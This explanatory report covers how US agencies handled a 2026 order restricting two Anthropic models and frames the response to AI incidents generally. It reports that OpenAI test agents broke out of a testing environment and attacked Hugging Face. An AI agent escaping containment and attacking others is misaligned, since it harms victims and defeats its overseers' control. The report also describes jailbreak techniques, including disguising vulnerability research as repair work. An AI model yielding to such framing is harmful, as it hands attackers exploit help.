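# How governments respond when a frontier AI model is suddenly restricted or causes an incident

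## What a sudden restriction is and who acts

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build these models, and many more firms, public bodies and individuals use them, mostly on computers they don't control. A sudden restriction is a loss or narrowing of access to a model with little or no notice, whoever causes it. The best-documented case so far began with the US Commerce Department's letter of 12 June 2026 to the developer Anthropic. In response, the company switched off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer worldwide within hours.

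### How a model reaches its users

Training a model produces its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the finished system. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. Some developers publish their weights. Anthropic, like most of its closest rivals, keeps its weights on servers it controls and sells API access. The customer's software sends a request over the internet, the model runs on the provider's servers, and only the answer is sent back.

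Several companies may stand between a model's developer and its user. A cloud platform can host the model and sell it under its own contract, a software firm can build a product on top of it, and a government agency can buy that product through a reseller. America.gov, the federal portal that opened on 29 September 2026, runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Someone who asks the portal about a passport has no contract with the company whose model she is using. If that company withdrew it, she would have no one to call, and the officials who run the portal would need to know which of its functions depended on the model. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a May 2026 workshop held by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST),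 the federal standards body, wanted stronger contract terms on who must notify whom of an incident and which vendor is responsible for what.

The reach of a restriction depends largely on whether people use the model through an API or have copies of its weights. The provider can refuse API requests from one account, one country or everybody, and can restore access the next day. Once weights have been published or stolen, an order to the developer does not affect the copies already on other people's machines. The most a government can then do is forbid people to use or share those copies, and enforce the ban where it has jurisdiction.

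But a provider can target a restriction only as precisely as it can identify its customers. The June letter concerned foreign nationals. Three days later, Minnesota law professor Rozenshtein (2026) explained in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so restricting some of them meant restricting everyone.

By contrast, a control on the weights alone would have affected employees who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents, because US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). As Rozenshtein points out, some of those employees may be the researchers best able to fix the fault that worried the government. Ordinary customers of a model sold through an API would notice nothing, because the weights never leave the developer's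 servers. Officials could also restrict only particular outputs, such as working attack code, but this narrower control depends on filters that can tell forbidden answers from permitted ones.

### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Those filters are one kind of safeguard. Developers also train a model to refuse certain requests, and they watch accounts for signs of abuse. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. For example, a user might present a forbidden request as fiction or break it into pieces that each look harmless.

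Jailbreaks vary widely in severity, from those that unlock a single type of answer that a search engine would also supply to those that remove nearly every restriction on a very capable model. Before an official can respond sensibly to a reported jailbreak, somebody has to find out what it unlocks, how reliably it works, and whether competing models give the same help without one. The government and Anthropic disagreed on these points in June, and no neutral party had settled them when the letter went out.

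An AI control incident occurs when an AI agent, meaning a model with tools that let it pursue a goal on its own, takes significant actions nobody instructed and breaches the limits its operator set. It starts with the model, whereas in a jailbreak a person makes the model misbehave. The definition comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance for developers from three federal bodies, NIST, NSA and CISA. The guidance excludes cases where an outsider planted the instructions, for instance by hiding commands in a document the agent reads, because the agent then did what somebody told it to do. It includes cases where the damage isn't digital, such as when an agent makes an unauthorized payment or moves machinery it should have left alone.

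The type of incident determines where investigators begin. After a jailbreak, they need to find the person responsible and have the filter repaired, whereas after a control incident they urgently need to find out whether the agent is still running and whether it has left a copy of itself anywhere.

### Four kinds of event

A sudden restriction can come from **a government order**, such as the June letter. To issue one, a government needs a statute that covers the model, evidence that will hold up against the company's reply, and some idea of what the company would have to do to get the order lifted.

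**A government purchasing ban.** Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply chain risk", a formal finding that lets agencies exclude a supplier from government contracts on security grounds. Private customers can keep using the company's models. Most of the work falls on the government, which has to find the model in its own systems, including inside products that contractors supply under other names, and replace it.

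A developer may withdraw a model on its own initiative. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in 2026 without an order from anyone. Officials have no decision to make in such cases, so they may not have prepared for them. They need early warning and a fallback for any public service that used the model. They also need to know why the developer withdrew it, because a rival's model may well have the same fault.

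**An incident caused by a model.** In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Before a government decides whether to restrict anything, it needs facts, and the company whose model did the damage usually holds most of them.

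A single event can fall into more than one category. An incident can lead a developer to withdraw a model, and if officials think the withdrawal is too slow or too small, they may issue an order. Even the June case was mixed. The letter covered foreigners, but Anthropic chose to cut off Americans too because it had no way to separate the two groups.

### The American bodies

In the US, the power to stop access to a model, the ability to test it and the job of running the government's own computers belong to different organisations.

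The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs export controls. It can send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on a named item or transaction. BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The legal basis of the June letter was not public when Rozenshtein wrote, but he thought BIS's export regulations were the most likely one. He also wrote that nobody had enforced export controls against access to an AI model before.

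The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department, tests AI models and is industry's main point of contact in government. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* describes it as the federal body responsible for evaluating frontier models. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 gave a related role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals-intelligence service. The order provides for a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and similar work. The NSA's director designates models that pass the threshold as "covered frontier models" after consulting, among others, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cyber policy.

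However, a designation does not stop anything. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, a law firm's summary, says that participation is voluntary and that the order expressly disclaims authority for mandatory licensing. Ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department restricted two models under other powers. The officials newly assigned to measure dangerous capability had no power to act on the result, and BIS, which could act, was using a tool designed for goods and know-how that cross borders. CAISI and BIS are both in the Commerce Department, but the NSA is not.

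Three more organisations matter mainly because the government is itself a customer:

- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, can issue binding directives to civilian agencies about the security of their systems. It also coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure such as banks, power grids and hospitals, most of which it cannot command.
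- The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), in the White House, writes the policies that agencies follow when they buy and use technology. It also reviews their major regulations before publication.
- The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates government-wide contracts. Many agencies buy software through them, so dropping a supplier there affects many offices at once.

A coordinating body was set up only after the summer. On 4 October President Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press story in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force has 120 days to recommend what the federal role should be, and STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) adds that its remit includes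 incident reporting and better use of existing powers. The Justice Department's similarly named Super Intelligence Task Force coordinates that department's investigations, prosecutions and lawsuits, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

### Why official documents now refer to "super intelligence"

Those names follow from Executive Order 14434, which the president signed on 29 September 2026. It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. According to the full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers exactly the technologies that an existing statute defines as artificial intelligence, at least until Congress or the president adopts another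 definition. Older regulations, contracts and presidential actions keep their wording.

Outside the federal government, "superintelligence" typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) notes. Federal agencies that use the word are not claiming that any particular system is that capable. An "SI control incident" in the guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is an AI control incident. Some agencies were still writing "AI" in December, when Giella's report came out.

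The change makes documents harder to find. The slides from NIST's workshop of 14 May 2026 are titled *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), but NIST later published its report on the workshop as *NIST Workshop on SI Incident Management*. CAISI, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The NSA's AI Security Center is now the Super Intelligence Security Center.

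### How an agency normally binds a firm

A US agency has only the powers that Congress has given it, so it needs a statute that lets it act. If none does, Congress has to pass one, which may take years or never happen. Remote use of AI may be such a case. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. Rozenshtein reads this as a sign that existing law may not cover them.

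An agency that has statutory authority and wants to bind a whole industry usually makes a rule, following basic steps set by the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Staff first draft a proposal, decide whom it covers and estimate what it will cost. If the rule is significant, OMB reviews the draft, often for weeks and sometimes for months. The agency then publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, and accepts comments from anyone, commonly for thirty to sixty days. It must read the comments and answer the serious objections, because a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important one. The agency then publishes the final rule, which generally takes effect at least thirty days later. The process commonly takes a year from first draft to legal force.

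The delay has benefits. Companies and outside experts can correct the agency's facts before anyone has to obey the rule, and the finished rule applies to competitors on the same terms.

An individual order is quicker because it binds one named party, but the agency ordinarily tells the firm the allegations against it and lets it answer in writing or at a hearing. With an "is informed" letter, BIS can impose the licence requirement first and leave any dispute until later. This makes the letter attractive in an emergency, but it is also why Rozenshtein complained that the June letter was "standardless". A company that receives such a letter has no published rule to check its conduct against, and a rival with an equally capable model may not receive one.

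### The tasks in a response

The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA divides a developer's work into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Notifying the government comes ninth among its ten practices, and for officials that notice is often where the work begins. Their own tasks are these:

1. **Learn what happened.** This may come through a formal report to a designated authority, through a looser exchange of information with companies and researchers, or from a victim or the press.
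2. **Judge how serious it is.** Somebody has to test the model or examine the logs, and decide whether the danger is continuing.
3. **Choose a legal power.** The choice fixes whom the measure can reach and whether it applies to weights, outputs or all use.
4. **Act faster than ordinary procedure allows.** The agency must also be able to defend that haste in court.
5. **Keep public services running.** Agencies need to know where they use the model and what they can put in its place.
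6. **End the restriction.** This requires a condition the company can meet and somebody competent to check that it has met it.

Officials can rarely take these steps in order. In June the Commerce Department acted while the two sides still disagreed about what the jailbreak could do, so the assessment of severity had to continue after the models were off. The condition for ending a restriction also needs attention much earlier than its place on the list suggests, because the company's engineers do not know what to fix until somebody writes that condition down.

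## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two newest models on 12 June 2026 and lifted the restriction eighteen days later. Reporters saw copies of the letters that imposed and lifted it, so there is little doubt about what the government ordered. Less is certain about the telephone calls and the danger of the fault that prompted them, because the public accounts come mostly from people with a stake in the matter, many of them unnamed.

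### Trouble before the release

In April, Anthropic had given an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of companies instead of the public, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The companies were to use it to fix their own systems before attackers found the flaws. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), which draws on conversations with more than half a dozen people involved, reports that this programme, Project Glasswing, had twelve launch partners and about forty more soon afterwards. Anthropic later gave the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. The company then told officials that it had added about fifty names, according to Washington Post reporting cited there. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China.

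The White House told reporters for Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that it threatened Anthropic with export controls when it learned of the firm's access, but a source close to Anthropic said the company cut the firm off without being threatened. The Post reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, Amazon's warning gave officials an opportunity to impose controls that some of them already wanted, which would help explain how they went from a phone call to a signed letter in about a day.

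On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for everybody and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like dangerous cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 was for a small group of vetted users, and AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, described it to customers as the same model without those classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set Fable's classifiers to refuse many probably harmless requests as a safety margin. Someone who gets past the classifiers may therefore have obtained only answers that were probably harmless, and much of the later argument was about whether Amazon's researchers had obtained anything more dangerous.

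A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who made a weaker claim, that Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and nobody objected. There was no established procedure for approving a release. The executive order of 2 June had given agencies until August to create a formal process for assessing models' cyber capabilities, so an approval in early June could have been anything from a signed memo to an informal phone call.

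### Amazon's report

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells Anthropic's models through its cloud. According to Anthropic, Amazon researchers tested Fable 5 in the week of its release and found a way to prompt it past its safeguards, getting it to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon would not confirm that it had run such tests, as the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* noted. It said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks.

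There are two accounts of how the finding reached the White House. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that the company promptly notified Anthropic. They said chief executive Andy Jassy then mentioned the problem on Thursday 11 June, during a call with White House officials that he had scheduled about another matter. The officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had been leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every frontier model, including those of Anthropic's rivals.

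*Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a Politico report, cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the company was answering an administration request for feedback. It remains unsettled whether the government asked for the test results or heard about them by luck, and the difference matters a great deal to anyone designing a reporting channel. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, but did not name them or describe what they had found.

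### Friday 12 June

By Friday morning, Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, was involved. She met with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other senior officials, and Bessent joined remotely, according to Cai and Haslett. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

Anthropic's side describes less warning. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company ninety minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", without further details. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that officials had never before indicated that they saw the export of Fable as such a threat. Both accounts could be true if the morning's conversations were about a jailbreak and nobody mentioned export or national security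 until 1 p.m.

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that, until further notice, the company must obtain a licence before giving Mythos or Fable to any destination worldwide or to any foreign person "wherever located". The Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties and explained how to apply for a licence. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the document as an "is informed" letter.

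In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might obtain the models. He did not mention Amazon or cybersecurity. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* pointed out that officials were giving reporters a different reason. Engineers who had only the letter would not have known that Fable's safeguards had a fault to repair.

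It is unclear when the ninety minutes began. If they began with the call at 1 p.m., the deadline was 2:30 p.m., almost three hours before the letter arrived. The Decoder counts them from the letter, which would put the deadline shortly before 7 p.m. Users lost access by about 10 p.m., so Anthropic seems to have missed the deadline either way, apparently without penalty.

Anthropic switched off both models for all customers and left its other models running. It could not check users' nationality, so serving Americans would have risked violating the order each time a foreigner in the United States logged in. The shutdown affected even the NSA, which was using the latest version of Mythos, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

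### Two accounts of the same fault

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar and still an adviser to the president, gave the administration's version on X the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had come forward with a jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or remove the model. "Dario refused," he added, as quoted in the Miami Herald. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the fault or pause access. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior officials told Politico they had used export controls as a last resort and that Bessent had warned Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision.

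A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. The two claims may conflict less than they seem to, because a company can refuse to withdraw a product and still be willing to repair it. Anthropic's eventual repair was not ready until the end of June, so if officials really allowed ninety minutes on 12 June, "fix it or remove it" was in practice a demand to remove it.

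Another allegation is more serious but has less evidence to support it. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that officials acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Albergotti could not identify the group or establish how it got in or how the White House found out. An Anthropic spokesperson told him that officials had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls.

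Anthropic argues that the bypass was narrow and exposed only ordinary capabilities. On the evening of the order, the company said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the bypass was used to find a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without one. It had received only verbal evidence from the government. It also said that no tester had yet found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities, although the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours trying before the launch.

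On 30 June Anthropic published a fuller comparison. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic names, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models, could produce the same demonstration of exploit code. The first statement had not mentioned exploit code. Anthropic may have had reasons for leaving it out that evening, but officials who knew of it would have found the statement incomplete.

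If the comparison is accurate, Amazon's researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that an attacker could not have got elsewhere, though the same bypass might still have led to more harmful output. Anthropic seems to have judged the bypass by its output, whereas officials, on CyberScoop's interpretation in *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, took Amazon's report as a sign that jailbreaks giving access to Mythos's full abilities were close. A harmless result can be a warning of worse ones if it required bypassing a safeguard that the developer had described as very strong. But that argument needs evidence that the safeguard was weak in general, and officials published none at the time.

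### What outsiders could check

Katie Moussouris, an outside expert, read Amazon's paper and wrote about it after Anthropic sent it to her and asked for her opinion. She runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Moussouris writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused when they asked for a security review. It complied when they presented the task as ordinary repair work, and after several manual steps they had scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris did not consider this a bypass, because defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. She also warned that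 nobody could block the behaviour without making the model worse at defence.

More than eighty security executives and experts signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the controls. The letter is decent evidence of what the profession thought of the controls but weak evidence about the fault, since Moussouris says the colleagues who signed with her had not read the paper. That leaves her as the only outside reader, and Anthropic chose her. Her description is detailed and agrees with the company's, and it deserves more weight than an anonymous official's one-word description, but it is not a substitute for publication. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Commerce for its technical evaluation on 18 June, according to the Office of Congressman Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026).

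Several facts that would decide who was right therefore lack independent confirmation:

- what Amodei was asked to do on Friday, and what he answered
- whether anyone linked to China used either model
- whether officials approved the release of Fable 5, and on what tests
- whether Amazon's technique would have worked on tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do

A neutral laboratory with the paper and access to the model could have worked on the last of these within days. The rest depend on records that the government and the company hold.

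### From impasse to partial approval

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. On Monday they met officials at the Commerce Department, where Cairncross joined them, and Lutnick held regular calls with the company, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had ended without agreement by Tuesday.

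In the first week, it was unclear what the government would require before restoring access. Press accounts at the time said officials were insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Many security researchers consider that impossible with current methods, and Anthropic had said much the same when it launched the model. But a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that, without a technical fix, a change of attitude might be enough, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy".

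On 18 June Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore access, with a joint framework for judging how serious future jailbreaks are. The first result came on Friday 26 June, when Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, citing "significant progress" and allowing Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations named in an annex. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the number at more than a hundred US institutions, including major companies and government agencies.

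Lutnick extended the permission to those organisations' foreign employees and to Anthropic's own, which removed the need to check employees' nationality. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards, because Anthropic could control its risk by choosing who used it. Fable 5 was open to anybody and depended on its classifiers, which Commerce was not yet ready to trust. Restoring Mythos 5 to a list of users also meant that officials were now deciding, customer by customer, who could have a commercial product. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a short list of government-approved partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he did not like "the idea of the government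 picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

### How the order ended

On 30 June Lutnick wrote to Brown again, saying that Commerce no longer required a licence for any export of the Mythos or Fable models, including their release to foreign nationals inside the United States, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 for users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned more slowly. On the day the controls ended, the company said it was still coordinating with the government before reopening the model to its wider group of domestic and international partners.

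Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. (CyberScoop gives 99.9%, a figure that does not appear in Anthropic's post.) When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to the older Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. The percentage does not measure how well Fable 5 resists other jailbreaks, which a clever attacker would try instead.

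The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledges this but gives no figure, so a security team cannot tell whether the extra blocking is a nuisance or a reason to use a different model. Moussouris had predicted roughly this result, since the blocked behaviour looks so much like everyday bug-fixing that a filter for one catches some of the other.

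CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, it is awkward for the department, because weakness in the old safeguards was the supposed justification for the order. Amazon also endorsed the repair. In AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, security chief Amy Herzog wrote that the company's red team, its in-house attackers, had worked with Anthropic on the protections, and that the result gave adversaries no significant new capabilities. Amazon's approval carries some weight because it had found the fault, but it is also an investor in Anthropic and was about to put Fable 5 back on sale.

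Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw and DW summarised, lists three negotiated commitments by Anthropic. The company will look for security risks and deal with them proactively, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic fails to meet its commitments. DW's summary gives no numbers or dates for any of the three, so the department would have wide discretion to decide that Anthropic had failed to meet them.

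Anthropic's own list is longer and more concrete. It promised:

- early access for government testers to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working beside the testers
- quick notice to officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and a look at its threat reports before publication
- computing power and dedicated teams for joint research
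- work on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry, along with a scale for rating jailbreaks that it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google

The classifier alone poorly explains why the government lifted the restrictions, whichever side was right about Amazon's technique. Blocking the technique removed very little danger if, as Anthropic argued, it exposed nothing special, and if it revealed a broader weakness, as officials believed, blocking one version left that weakness in place. Officials may also have learned something reassuring from two weeks of close work on the model. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick citing an evaluation by BIS of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models.

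Still, the promises about reporting and early access look like the larger part of the deal. They bear on the complaint officials made most often, that Anthropic had not taken them seriously. Lutnick's summary in September, "They've done what we asked," also suggests this (Axios, *Lutnick*, 2026).

### What officials had to improvise

Five decisions in this case had no settled procedure behind them when Jassy picked up the phone.

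- **Threshold.** An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were no threat because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set, and that anything at that level or above would have to go through the government. The bar was thus a particular product. A developer could not measure a new model against it, and the classified benchmark that the June executive order called for was still to come.
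- **Evidence.** Officials relied on an unpublished report from one company and on calls from several others. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). The government had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, so it had results of its own to set beside Amazon's. It is unclear whether anyone did so on 12 June.
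- **Scope.** The reported fault lay in Fable 5's safeguards, yet the order also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had deliberately released to vetted users with fewer of them. A jailbreak cannot explain that choice, though a worry about foreign access to the underlying model could. Officials also drew no line between adversaries and allies.
- **Notice.** In ninety minutes Anthropic could switch a model off, but it could not build a nationality check or train a classifier. The short deadline therefore widened the order in practice, from foreign nationals to everyone.
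- **Conditions for ending.** Lutnick's first letter told Anthropic how to apply for a licence and gave no end date. The terms took shape in the talks that followed. In mid-July Kessler told Congress that the controls had been a step toward objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models, as Swift (2026), in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, reports. Anthropic had to get its models back before those standards existed.

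## Which plans existed and what they leave out

When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US agencies had a national plan for cyberattacks, a guide to sharing information about attacks on AI systems, and a ten-day-old executive order on frontier models. None of these was a playbook for restricting a model, meaning an advance plan setting out who decides, on what evidence, by which steps, and how the restriction ends. Agencies have published much more since June, but most of it covers what developers should do when their own agents misbehave.

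### Plans written for cyberattacks

The 2016 National Cyber Incident Response Plan describes how federal agencies, state and local governments and private companies coordinate during a major cyberattack, according to the American Hospital Association's *CISA seeks comments on updated National Cyber Incident Response Plan*. CISA released a draft update in December 2024 and took comments on it until 14 February 2025. Matthews still called it a draft nearly two years later in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*.

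The draft includes a scale for rating incidents, with a colour for each level:

- Level 0 (white): an unconfirmed or insignificant incident
- Level 1 (green): unlikely to have wider consequences
- Level 2 (yellow): could have wider consequences
- Level 3 (orange): likely to have a measurable effect on national security, public safety, the economy or similar interests
- Level 4 (red): severe, and likely to have significant consequences
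- Level 5 (black): an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of government or American lives

In a major incident, a Cyber Unified Coordination Group drawn from several agencies would run the federal response. As Matthews describes the draft, the FBI would investigate and counter the attackers, CISA would give technical help to the affected organisations, and intelligence officials would gather and analyse information about the threat.

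The scale would have done little to settle how serious the jailbreak was in June. Researchers had given a demonstration, but nobody had reported an attack carried out with Fable 5. An official who accepted Anthropic's view of the jailbreak would have rated it white or green, while one who thought it gave access to Mythos's full abilities could have justified yellow or orange. The scale is only useful once somebody has tested what the jailbreak can do.

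The levels also describe only the harm from an incident, not the harm from the response. This hardly matters in an ordinary cyberattack, because CISA's technical help rarely hurts anyone. But when a government restricts a model, the restriction itself may do most of the immediate damage by cutting off customers who had nothing to do with the fault. An official therefore needs some way to compare the two harms before signing a restriction.

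The plan fits the July attack on Hugging Face much better. The victim's systems needed repair and the intrusion needed investigating, so the FBI and CISA had recognisable jobs. But the attackers were test agents belonging to OpenAI, an American company, and the quickest way to stop them was to reach the people there who could switch them off. The plan gives little help with that because it was designed around hostile hackers.

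CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* of January 2025 is closer to the subject, but it is mainly a guide to voluntary information sharing. It lists what AI companies and their customers should send CISA about attacks on AI systems or flaws in them, and describes what CISA may do with the information. Amazon could arguably have reported its finding about Fable 5 this way, but its chief executive took it to the Treasury secretary instead. CISA would have had no power to stop the sale of a commercial model, and no instructions for passing the matter to an agency that did.

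The White House recognized part of this gap in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, which called on NIST to build AI incidents into existing response doctrine, best practices and the capabilities of response teams, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. NIST held its workshop on the subject in May 2026, ten months after the recommendation. Officials had therefore only begun collecting advice when the June order came four weeks later.

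### Executive Order 14409 step by step

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. He had declined to sign a very similar draft less than two weeks earlier because he worried it would stifle innovation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found one substantive difference: the draft gave the government 90 days of early access to new models, and the signed order cut this to 30.

The part on frontier models, whose text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA sixty days to set up the following process:

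1. Officials develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations, and choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules that protect its trade secrets and limit what officials can do with the model.
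4. The developer and the government may together choose "trusted partners", who get the model before everyone else.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. The order sets no limit on how long a model stays with the partners, so a developer that takes every step could wait much longer than a month to sell its model to the public.

The order also gave the Treasury thirty days to form a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities in ordinary software, with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for vulnerabilities so that participants do not duplicate or obstruct each other's work, confirms that the flaws are real, and helps distribute the repairs in order of urgency. This becomes more useful as AI models find more flaws, because a company that receives thousands of reports needs to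 know which to fix first. But a software patch from a third party cannot repair a jailbreak, which is a weakness in a model's safeguards, and the order does not mention jailbreaks. The clearinghouse was also not due until 2 July, two days after Commerce lifted its controls.

The order also required CISA to issue binding directives on defending civilian agencies' systems, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The government therefore planned to give organisations with small technical staffs access to the most capable models, but did not say what they should do if a model became unavailable.

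The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed to several weaknesses a month later. The order left "covered frontier model" undefined and relied on existing budgets, and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for the following year. The review could miss risks if major developers declined to take part, officials drew the criteria too narrowly, or 30 days proved too short. Collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems could also attract attackers.

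The agencies reportedly completed the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to fail them, and an adversary could learn what the NSA considers dangerous. There is less reason to keep the surrounding procedure secret, such as whom a developer contacts and how soon it gets an answer. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that a classified threshold gives the government some discretion to widen or narrow its review without telling anyone.

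### Whether the framework is voluntary

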